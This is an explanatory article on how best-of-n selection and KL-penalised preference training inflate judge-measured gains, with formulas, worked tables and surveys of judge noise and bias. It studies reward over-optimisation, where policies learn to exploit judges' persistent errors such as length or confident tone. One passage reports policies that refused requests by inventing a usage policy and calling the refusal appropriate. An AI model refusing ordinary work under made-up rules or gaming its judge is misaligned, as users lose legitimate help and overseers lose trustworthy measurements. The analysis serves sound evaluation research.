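# How selection strength inflates measured preference gains in online and offline alignment

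## Stating which gain is being measured

Preference training adjusts a language model toward responses that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot read every response that a training run produces, so developers leave most of the scoring to a judge, which is either a reward model (a network fitted to people's past choices) or a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Because judges make mistakes, a procedure that favours the highest-scoring responses will favour good ones but also some that are overrated. The improvement measured by the judge therefore tends to exceed the improvement that people would find. Developers report several different quantities as "the gain", so anyone who wants to estimate the excess first has to specify which one they mean.

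### How preference training uses its labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the textbook pipeline in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, typically prompts that each have two responses and a label for the one a person chose, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model. The model being trained is the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy.

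Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that a person prefers response 1:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal reward scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one unit has about a 73% chance. Only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so a single reward score means nothing by itself.

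The policy then has to maximise its average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here x is a prompt and y a response. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. We can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward. Some recent runs drop the penalty, so only the length of training and the optimiser's settings limit the drift.

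Reinforcement learning uses the human labels at one remove. The labels shape the reward model, the policy writes responses, and each update makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. In the common variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization), "average" means the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same penalised objective without a separate reward model. It takes labelled pairs and minimises

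−log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen response, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises the rejected one. A wrong label therefore reaches a DPO policy directly, whereas in reinforcement learning it passes through the reward model first. A cruder method is best-of-n: draw n responses, keep the one with the highest score, and either show it to the user or fine-tune on it.

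### Offline training and the two things called online

Offline training uses a fixed set of response pairs. In the formal version in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the reference policy generates all the responses before fitting starts, so the fitted model cannot affect the data. In online training, the current policy generates the responses, and the labels arrive as training proceeds. There is a continuum between the two. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the responses. A run is online if this model is refreshed at every update and offline if it is never refreshed after the start. They called intervals of 5 to 100 updates semi-online.

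That definition leaves open who labels the new responses, and researchers use the word "online" for two quite different answers.

Some online runs use a fixed judge to label new responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) fitted a preference model to a set of labelled pairs, froze it, and used it to label the current policy's responses. Their offline runs trained directly on the same labelled pairs. Going online this way adds new responses but no new information about what people want. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a fixed judge for open-ended instructions, pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt according to a public reward model.

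The other answer is new human labels, or simulated ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF as a loop: draw a prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, ask which is preferred, add the result to the dataset, then refit both the reward and the policy. Meta did something close to this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected new comparisons from annotators in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in total, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike its training data.

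The ambiguity can mislead a careful reader. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that an online algorithm with fewer than 20,000 preference choices matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The online runs collect new choices, simulated by a large reward model, after every batch of 64 prompts. The offline baseline collects all its choices on responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model once, but then trains the policy on its own current samples, scored by that frozen reward model. Tang and colleagues would call this baseline online. The tenfold reduction in choices therefore reflects labels collected during training and a better choice of which responses to compare, and is only weak evidence about the value of fresh sampling alone.

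Inflation depends a good deal on who or what labels the preferences. A frozen judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the policy can shift toward outputs the judge overrates. New labels at least give the developer a chance to find and correct those mistakes.

### True gain, measured gain and inflation

Write Q for the average true quality of a policy's responses over the prompts of interest, and J for the average score that a judge gives them, on the same scale. Then:

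true gain = Q(policy) − Q(reference policy)

measured gain = J(policy) − J(reference policy)

inflation = measured gain − true gain

Rearranging the terms shows that inflation equals the judge's average error on the policy's responses minus its average error on the reference policy's responses. A judge that scores every response five points too high therefore causes no inflation. Inflation arises when training moves the policy toward responses on which the judge's error is more favourable.

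The subtraction requires a common scale, which raw reward scores lack. Win rates against a fixed opponent provide one, as do scores rescaled to units of true quality.

Two related papers define similar quantities. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tracks a judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers that a judge accepts minus the share that a hidden answer key marks correct. The inflation is the change in that gap over training. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better. They call the excess in a single version's score "inflation" and the excess in a gain "overstatement", so their overstatement corresponds to the definition above.

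In mathematics, true gain can be measured against an answer key. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on grade-school problems against judges that could not see the reference answers. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 0.04 on average in any of 12 policy–judge pairings. Any rise in acceptance beyond the rise in accuracy was inflation. The room for true gain was small, though, because the same recipe raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 0.054 when correct answers were the reward.

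Open-ended writing has no answer key, so experimenters often treat the verdicts of a "gold" judge as the truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its labels. Policies trained against judges that score without reasoning earned ever higher rewards from those judges while their gold scores began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges did very well with the gold judge too, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. This counts as a large true gain by the gold judge's standard, though hardly any user would agree. Claims about gains therefore have to name the judge used for measured gain and the standard used for true gain.

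### Three numbers reported as the gain

Judges make two kinds of error, and selection affects them differently. Fresh noise changes each time the judge scores the same response, as when a prompted model samples its verdict. Persistent error stays the same each time; the usual example is a bonus for longer responses.

**The score of the selected responses.** A developer draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and compares its score with that of a typical response. Lambert illustrates the selection step with a table of rewards for five prompts with four responses each. The five winners average 0.76 and all twenty responses average 0.51, an apparent gain of 0.25 before any training. *Llama 2* plots the same comparison for up to 100 samples per prompt and describes the gap between the maximum and median reward as the "potential gain" from fine-tuning on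 the best response. This is the simplest form of the selection effect, because the same score both picks the response and measures its quality, so the measured gain includes both fresh noise and persistent error.

**The score of fresh responses from the trained policy.** Here the developer samples new responses after training and averages the judge's scores over all of them. Nobody has picked these responses for their scores, so fresh noise averages out. Persistent error does not, because selection has already acted on the policy itself: training raised the probability of whatever earned high scores, the judge's recurring mistakes included. (The reward curve in a reinforcement-learning log is nearly the same quantity, measured on training prompts.)

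*Llama 2* allows a rough comparison of judges by win rate against ChatGPT. Judged by Meta's own reward models, the chat model beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness from the third RLHF version onward. Meta's researchers warned that these reward models might favour their model and repeated the comparison with GPT-4, which gave a smaller lead, with a win rate still above 60% for the latest version. Human raters, comparing the largest model with ChatGPT on helpfulness, preferred it 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, which comes to about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The human comparison used different prompts, so inflation may not account for the whole difference. Still, the lead shrinks from the reward models to GPT-4 to human raters, as one would expect if the policy had learned the training judge's errors.

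**The score of the best checkpoint.** A training run saves many intermediate versions of the policy, and developers usually keep the one that evaluates best. This adds another round of selection, which compares averages over an evaluation set instead of single responses. The chosen checkpoint scores highest partly because it is better and partly because of luck in the prompts and samples used for the comparison. This luck adds to any persistent error already in the policy, and the score used to choose the checkpoint includes it. Asghari and colleagues chose their offline baseline's checkpoint by its win rate on 1,000 prompts and reported results on another 1,000, so the published figure excludes the luck from the first set. Lanchantin and colleagues chose theirs with the training judge on about 470 held-out examples and reported scores from other judges on other benchmarks.

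### The winner's curse in its smallest case

This happens even when the judge is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. Its smallest example, quoted in full in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option looks 0.85 better than it is on average.

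None of the estimates is biased upward on its own. By symmetry, the lowest of the three averages −0.85 and the middle one averages 0, so the errors cancel across the set. Choosing the highest estimate keeps its upward error and discards the errors that would have offset it. This is the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang treat over-optimization of reward models as its counterpart in RLHF.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed the example with the true values spread apart. Even when a spacing of one standard deviation lets the decision maker pick the best option 73% of the time, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. The excess grows with the number of options. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts it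 at about two standard deviations for thirty equal options. A general formula relates the excess to the number of options and the reliability of the scores.

Suppose the three options are responses of equal quality to one prompt, and the estimates are a judge's scores. The selected response's score shows a gain of 0.85, although the true gain is zero. If the judge's error is entirely fresh noise, scoring the selected response again gives an average gain of zero. If the error is entirely persistent, the second score is the same 0.85, and a policy trained on many such responses can learn to produce the features the judge overrates. When the error variance is split evenly between fresh and persistent error, the second score averages about 0.42.

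Offline training selects once from a fixed set of responses. Online training draws new candidates and selects again at every step, which gives it more chances to find both better responses and responses the judge scores too highly. Does stronger online selection overstate the improvement by more? Can someone who sees mainly the judge's scores correct for the overstatement?

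## Predicting the inflation from selection strength

In the simplest statistical model of a judge, stronger selection increases the absolute inflation but doesn't change the share of the measured gain that is real. Multiplying the measured gain by that share gives the real gain. The model's two inputs are selection strength, expressed as n or as a KL divergence, and reliability, the share of the variance in judge scores that comes from true quality.

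### Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. They built on Harrison and March (1984), whose term for the gap between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker had estimated was "postdecision surprise". The theorem needs very little. Take several options with fixed true values, and estimate each one with an error that averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with one chain of inequalities:

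estimate(pick) − value(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first step holds because the best option's true value is at least as high as the pick's, so subtracting it gives an equal or smaller result. The second holds because the pick has the highest estimate. If we repeat the estimation many times with the true values unchanged, the best option stays the same and its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more. This average is strictly positive whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one.

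The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, equal error variances or independent errors. It doesn't give the size of the overestimate, which depends on how easily errors can change the winner. In the three-option example from the previous section, the overestimate is still 0.21 error standard deviations when neighbouring options are two standard deviations apart. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reprint the figures that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, so anyone testing code against this example should use the corrected figures.

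The inflation also depends on the correlation between errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. For the same reason, only differences in error between responses to the same prompt can inflate a best-of-n gain, so the model has to use within-prompt variances.

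### The normal model

The score of a single response is J = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the judge's error, both measured from the reference policy's average on the prompt. We assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, and that the n responses are independent draws from the reference policy. The gain from best-of-n then follows in three steps.

1. J is normal, with variance Var(Q) + Var(E). The highest of n scores averages k(n) · SD(J), where k(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
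2. Responses with score j have an average quality of reliability × j. The covariance of Q and J equals Var(Q), because the error is independent of quality. The regression line of quality on score therefore has slope Var(Q)/Var(J), which is the reliability, and for normal variables this line gives the exact average.
3. The selection uses only J. A winner with score j is therefore, on average, exactly as good as any other response with score j, and step 2 applies to winners too.

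Together these give:

measured gain = k(n) · SD(J)

true gain = reliability · k(n) · SD(J)

inflation = (1 − reliability) · k(n) · SD(J)

Researchers have derived these formulas in several ways. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao et al., 2025) derives the true gain for a robot that samples candidate actions and executes the one a learned verifier scores highest. Its formula stayed close to the average of 10,000 simulated trials. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives step 2 for reward models under the name "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hu and Tang derive the inflation formula and identify the true-gain formula as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will keep.

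The factor k(n) grows slowly, from 0.56 for two responses to 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. For large n it behaves like √(2 ln n), but that expression alone is far too high at the values of n people use. At n = 16 it gives 2.35, while the exact value is 1.77. Li and colleagues add two correction terms, which gives 1.85 at n = 16 and 2.40 at n = 64, where the exact value is 2.34. For small n, simulating k(n) or looking it up in a table is safer.

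### The running example

Suppose the true quality of the reference policy's responses to a prompt has variance 1. A gain of 1 makes the average response as good as one that beats 84% of the reference policy's responses. Suppose also that the judge's persistent error has variance 0.6 and its fresh noise has variance 0.4. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, so their reliability is 0.5.

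The table splits the winner's expected score into its three sources. The KL column comes from a formula derived below.

| n | k(n) | KL (nats) | Judge gain | True gain | Persistent error | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
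| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The last two columns add up to the inflation, which rises from 0.40 at n = 2 to 1.66 at n = 64. The inflation stays at half the judge gain in every row because the true gain and the inflation are both proportional to k(n). A developer who moves from 16 samples to 64 can expect the judge gain to rise by 0.82 and the true gain to users to rise by 0.41.

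When the judge scores the winners again, the fresh noise from the first scoring drops out. At n = 16 the second score averages 2.00 for a true gain of 1.25, so 62.5% of the reported gain is real, compared with 50% for the first score. The right multiplier therefore depends on which score the developer reports. For the score used to select the winners, it is the reliability of a single score, 0.5 here. For the second score, it is the reliability the judge would have with its fresh noise averaged away, 1/1.6 = 0.625.

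Reliability is easy to confuse with the fraction of a perfect judge's gain that a noisy judge can recover. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines this fraction. Under the normal model, it equals the correlation between score and quality within a prompt, which is the square root of the reliability. In the example it is 0.71, since a perfect judge choosing among 16 responses would gain 1.77 and this one gains 1.25. Even so, half of the gain shown by this judge's scores is error. The recovered fraction helps a developer decide whether to get a better judge, while the reliability helps them decide how much of the reported gain to believe.

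The fraction also stops being constant when developers report win rates. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, by the judge's own scores, the winner of best-of-n beats a new draw from the reference policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, and exactly that often when scores never tie. In the example, the judge's win rate is 67%, 94% and 98% for n = 2, 16 and 64. By true quality, a normal approximation gives about 62%, 83% and 90%. The gap grows from 5 points to 11 and then narrows to 8 because the judge's win rate is already near 100% and can barely rise further. A narrowing gap in win rates is therefore poor evidence that a judge has become more trustworthy.

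### From n to KL divergence

Training runs have no n, so comparing them with best-of-n requires a measure of selection strength that applies to both. The usual measure is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which has a simple formula for best-of-n.

Rank the reference policy's possible responses to a prompt by score, and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls near u with n·uⁿ⁻¹ times the ordinary probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners, or ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u). For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n. Hence:

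KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two responses share one, and an upper bound otherwise. Beirami and colleagues had already disproved the common claim that it is always exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. Even if the policy always gives the preferred output, it is only 0.69 nats from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16 and paragraphs that each have a probability below one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats, but it can be large for one-word answers.

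Fresh noise also makes the formula an overestimate, because noise partly determines which response wins, so the winning responses are less unusual than their scores. In the running example, the winners of best-of-16 are about 1.4 nats from the reference policy by a normal approximation, rather than the 1.84 in the table.

The derivation uses the ranking of responses but not its accuracy, so a judge that ranks purely by length produces the same KL divergence as a perfect judge. KL therefore measures how strongly a procedure has selected, and the judge's reliability has to be determined separately.

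### A policy trained with a KL penalty

The penalised objective from the previous section has a known optimum, which both Mroueh and Beirami and colleagues use:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's probability rises or falls exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes the change steeper. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, this reweighting moves the whole bell curve to the right by Var(r)/β without changing its width. The KL divergence is then Var(r)/(2β²), and eliminating β gives:

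gain in reward = SD(r) · √(2 · KL)

The reward r here is each response's mean score, which includes persistent error but no fresh noise. In the running example, r therefore has variance 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and standard deviation 1.26. A real run scores each response only once or a few times, so some fresh noise will affect its updates.

Set the KL divergence to 1.84 nats, the formula's value for best-of-16. This requires β = 0.66. Average quality moves by 1/0.66 = 1.51 and average persistent error by 0.6/0.66 = 0.91, so fresh samples from the trained policy score 2.42 higher for a true gain of 1.51. The same calculation at the other divergences gives:

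| KL (nats) | Gain in score of fresh samples | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 1.84 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 0.91 |
| 3.17 | 3.19 | 1.99 | 1.20 |

The real share is 62.5% throughout, the same as for best-of-n winners that the judge has scored again.

At 1.84 nats, the trained policy's true gain is 0.27 higher than that of best-of-16. Slightly more than half the difference comes from averaging out the fresh noise, since best-of-16 with a noise-free score would gain 1.40. The rest comes from the exponential form, which achieves the largest possible reward for a given KL divergence. Mroueh proved that no policy can gain more than SD(r) · √(2 · KL) when the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a normal curve's. With normal rewards, the optimal policy reaches this limit and best-of-16 falls about 8% short.

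Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advised against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, such as a change of phrasing that the judge ignores, and this drift still adds to the KL. The square-root formula therefore gives a ceiling on the gain of a real run, so putting the run's KL into it and multiplying by 1 − reliability will usually overestimate the inflation.

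When the judge's scores are available, it is better to estimate the true gain from the measured gain than from n or KL. The third step of the derivation holds for any procedure that acts on the score alone, so the true gain is the measured gain times the appropriate reliability, whether the developer used best-of-n, reinforcement learning or something in between. Gao and colleagues' experiments support this approach, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against the training judge's score than against KL. A developer needs n or KL mainly to predict a gain before running anything.

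### Why harder selection still helps

In this model, stronger selection never lowers expected true quality, because expected quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the reliability whenever reliability is above zero. Choosing the highest-scoring response is also the right decision when all the scores are equally reliable, since shrinking them all by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment amounts to the same shrinkage here. The error is in forecasting the chosen response's quality from its score, which is too high on average. Gao and colleagues point out that if true reward ever falls as the judge's score rises, as it did in their experiments, some assumption of the model has failed.

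The mildest failure comes from the grading scale. Language-model judges often give whole-number grades, so many responses tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should have recovered 27% of the available gain, but it recovered 21%, with a tie rate of 67%. The extreme case is a pass/fail judge. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time and the judge's verdict is right 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. By Li and colleagues' formula for binary rewards, choosing among ten answers raises accuracy to 66%, while the share of chosen answers that the judge passes rises from 26% to 95%. Sampling more answers barely helps, because only 69% of the answers that pass are correct and the judge cannot rank them. The real share of the measured gain is constant here too, at about two thirds, but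 the gain soon stops growing.

The formula also assumes that developers always keep the top scorer, but many keep a new version only if it scores above the current one. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate that is truly worse than the current version, with measurement noise whose standard deviation equals the true loss. About 16% of such candidates pass by luck. For those that pass, the measured effect exceeds the true effect by an average of 1.53 times the true loss, so the harmful change looks like an improvement about half as large as the harm. Picking the top scorer from one candidate causes no inflation in the normal model, so all of the inflation here comes from the acceptance rule.

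Constant reliability is a much stronger assumption. The model applies the same slope to a response at the 50th percentile and to one at the 99.9th, but a reward model is trained on few responses like the second. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model is accurate and calibrated on average, the data come from randomised treatment, and the analyst estimates on a separate sample. The fitted model is a straight line, and the optimiser chooses the point at its end, where data are sparse. The realised outcome there is zero, so the whole predicted gain is error. Measuring reliability on typical responses would not have revealed this. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) attribute the rise and subsequent fall in best-of-n accuracy as n grows to atypical responses of this sort.

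The shape of the error distribution matters even if its variance is constant. When one response is better than another by 1 point and the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the better response is 4.5 times as likely as the worse one to score 2 points above the worse one's true quality, and 33 times as likely to score 4 points above it. Extreme scores are then strong evidence of quality. With Laplace error, whose tails fall off exponentially, the ratio stays the same however high the score. With a heavy-tailed error such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the ratio falls from 3.1 at 2 points to 1.5 at 10 and approaches 1, so the most extreme scores carry almost no information about quality.

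Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result of training a policy with a KL penalty depends on the tails of the error. When the error has light tails, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. When it has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which favours the normal model for similar judges, though they warned that future sources of reward might differ.

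Small-scale checks may not reveal the difference. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that two judges can give practically identical best-of-n curves up to any chosen n and then diverge. In its construction, true quality rises to the best attainable value under a judge with normal error but returns to the reference policy's average under the other judge. A developer who has confirmed the predicted gain at n = 16 can rely on the prediction up to that n, but needs evidence about the tails of the judge's error before extending the table to n = 1,000.

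## Estimating how much of a judge's score is error

The running example assumes a reliability of 0.5, but developers of real systems must estimate it from two measurements. They can score the same responses twice to measure the fresh noise, then compare the scores with human ratings to estimate how much of the rest is true quality. Many studies make only the first measurement, which is much cheaper but can make a poor judge look excellent.

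### Scoring the same responses twice

To estimate the variance of the fresh noise, we can sample several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and have the judge score each response twice, in separate calls. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two scores. In the running example, the average squared difference is 0.8, so the fresh noise has variance 0.4, a fifth of the total variance of 2.

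The next step is to subtract each prompt's average and correlate the first scores with the second. True quality and persistent error both recur in the second score, so both raise the correlation, which is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. That matches the fall from 2.50 to 2.00 when the judge scores the best-of-16 winners again, but their true gain is only 1.25. The repeat correlation is therefore an upper limit on reliability. For a reward model that returns the same score every time, that limit is 1, which is uninformative because reliability can never exceed 1.

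The psychometric terms used in this literature can hide the difference between quality and persistent error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes the agreement among 50 repeated scores as the share of variance due to genuine quality differences. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a coefficient of 0.7, computed without any human ratings, as 70% true quality. Both measures also include persistent error.

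A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open-weight judges score 300 responses written by GPT-2. LLaMA-3-8B gave a response the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine people agreed almost perfectly with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations. These judges are weak by current standards, but a stronger judge could have the same problem to a lesser degree, and repeat scoring wouldn't reveal it.

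Repeat scoring can also fail when replies are cached. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments and found that the service relaying the calls had initially answered 99.8% of the repeats with a stored copy of the first reply, which made the fresh noise appear to be zero. Logging each reply's identifier revealed the fault.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates judge error from the spread of scores across reworded versions of a response. The versions keep the same meaning, so their true quality should be the same. This method detects reactions to phrasing that repeated scoring of identical text misses, but it does not detect errors common to all the versions.

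### How noisy and biased current judges are

Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't remove fresh noise, even though it should make the output deterministic. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with the same settings and temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each and found large differences in noise between them, so a developer can't rely on a figure measured on a different judge. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

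Rerunning the judge changes close calls most often. In Yorke's data, a rerun changed 43% of the outcomes that another run had scored as exact ties, and about 5% of those with a wide margin. This matters for best-of-n because the top candidates often have similar scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables, three times over. The top-scoring outputs were the same all three times for only 41% of the tables.

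Repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose a judge, because a more repeatable judge may also call more ties, and a tie gives a selection procedure no basis for choosing between two options. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But 41.6% differed from those of the default setup, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

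Yorke also compared different judges. GPT-4.1 agreed with its own reruns at a kappa of 0.76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), while pairs of judges from different companies agreed at 0.44 to 0.55. Unless the other judges are much noisier than GPT-4.1, fresh noise can't explain the difference, so at least one judge in each pair must be making persistent errors. Errors that both judges share don't show up in this comparison.

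Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, deliberately induced persistent errors in judges. In pairs of responses with a known human preference, they gave the worse response an irrelevant advantage, such as extra length, a confident tone or a claim that most people prefer it. Across 18 judges and 12 such biases, between 10% and 42% of previously correct verdicts became wrong. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs predicted this weakness poorly. Two reward models both scored 83%, but one then got 11% of its previously correct verdicts wrong and the other 23%.

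Some of those flips aren't evidence of bias, because the alterations also turned some wrong verdicts into correct ones. For the sturdier of the two reward models, 288 verdicts went from correct to wrong and 243 went from wrong to correct, a small difference. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. The test also sets the irrelevant cue against true quality in every pair, which ordinary sampling doesn't do. Its results identify features that a policy might learn to exploit, but the percentages don't estimate persistent-error variance.

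### Comparing the scores with human ratings

To estimate reliability itself, collect human ratings for a sample of responses and regress them on the judge's scores within prompts. Write H for a human rating, equal to true quality Q plus the rater's own error. Then:

slope = Cov(H, J) / Var(J) = [Var(Q) + Cov(human error, judge error)] / Var(J)

If the two errors are independent, the covariance term is zero and the slope equals the reliability, which is 0.5 in the running example. Noise in the human ratings makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas it would lower a correlation. The independence condition is harder to meet than accuracy, which the method doesn't require of raters. Hurried raters and the judge may both reward confident mistakes, for example. If their errors have a covariance of 0.2 as a result, the slope is 0.6 and the developer will overestimate the true gain.

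The regression must also have the human rating as its outcome. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports the opposite slope for a GPT-5 judge, whose score rose by 0.18 points for each point of reference quality within a prompt. Together with the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, this implies a slope of about 0.40 when reference quality is regressed on the judge's score. A 10-point gain in this judge's score would then correspond to a true gain of about 4 points. Multiplying by the squared correlation, 0.07, would give less than one point. The two multipliers agree only if a point of quality raises the judge's score by one point on average, as in the running example. Otherwise, the slope is the right multiplier because it includes the conversion between units.

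The same judge shows why the analysis has to stay within prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, because some prompts get better responses than others and its scores reflected this. About three quarters of the variance in its scores was between prompts, and that variance can't help choose among responses to the same prompt.

Estimating the slope with a 95% margin of about ±0.10 takes 300 human ratings, if each response in the running example gets one rating and the rating's error variance equals the variance of true quality. With 100 ratings the margin is about ±0.17, and with 30 it is about ±0.31. These counts exclude one response per prompt, because estimating the prompt's average uses one up, so 100 prompts with four rated responses each count as 300. Even a margin of ±0.10 leaves the true gain from best-of-16 anywhere between 1.0 and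 1.5. Rating more responses narrows the margin more than rating the same ones repeatedly. Nine ratings for each of 100 responses give a margin of ±0.11, while one rating for each of 900 responses gives ±0.06.

Published advice on sample size is mostly for tasks other than estimating a judge's reliability. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for comparing systems with a bias-corrected test. In the running example, 30 labels would only narrow the reliability to between 0.19 and 0.81. The guide also recommends choosing the responses to label at random and tuning the judge's instructions on separate data, and both recommendations apply here. A developer who tries several instructions and keeps the one that best fits the labels will overestimate the judge's reliability, for the same reason that a best-of-n score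 overestimates quality. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more of the human ratings on the kinds of item where the judge predicts them poorly.

### Why the slope may not hold for selected responses

A slope fitted to randomly chosen responses depends mostly on those with ordinary scores. The winners of best-of-16 score 1.77 standard deviations above average, and only about a dozen of 300 randomly chosen responses score that high. That is so few ratings that they would hardly show whether the judge's errors get worse near the top.

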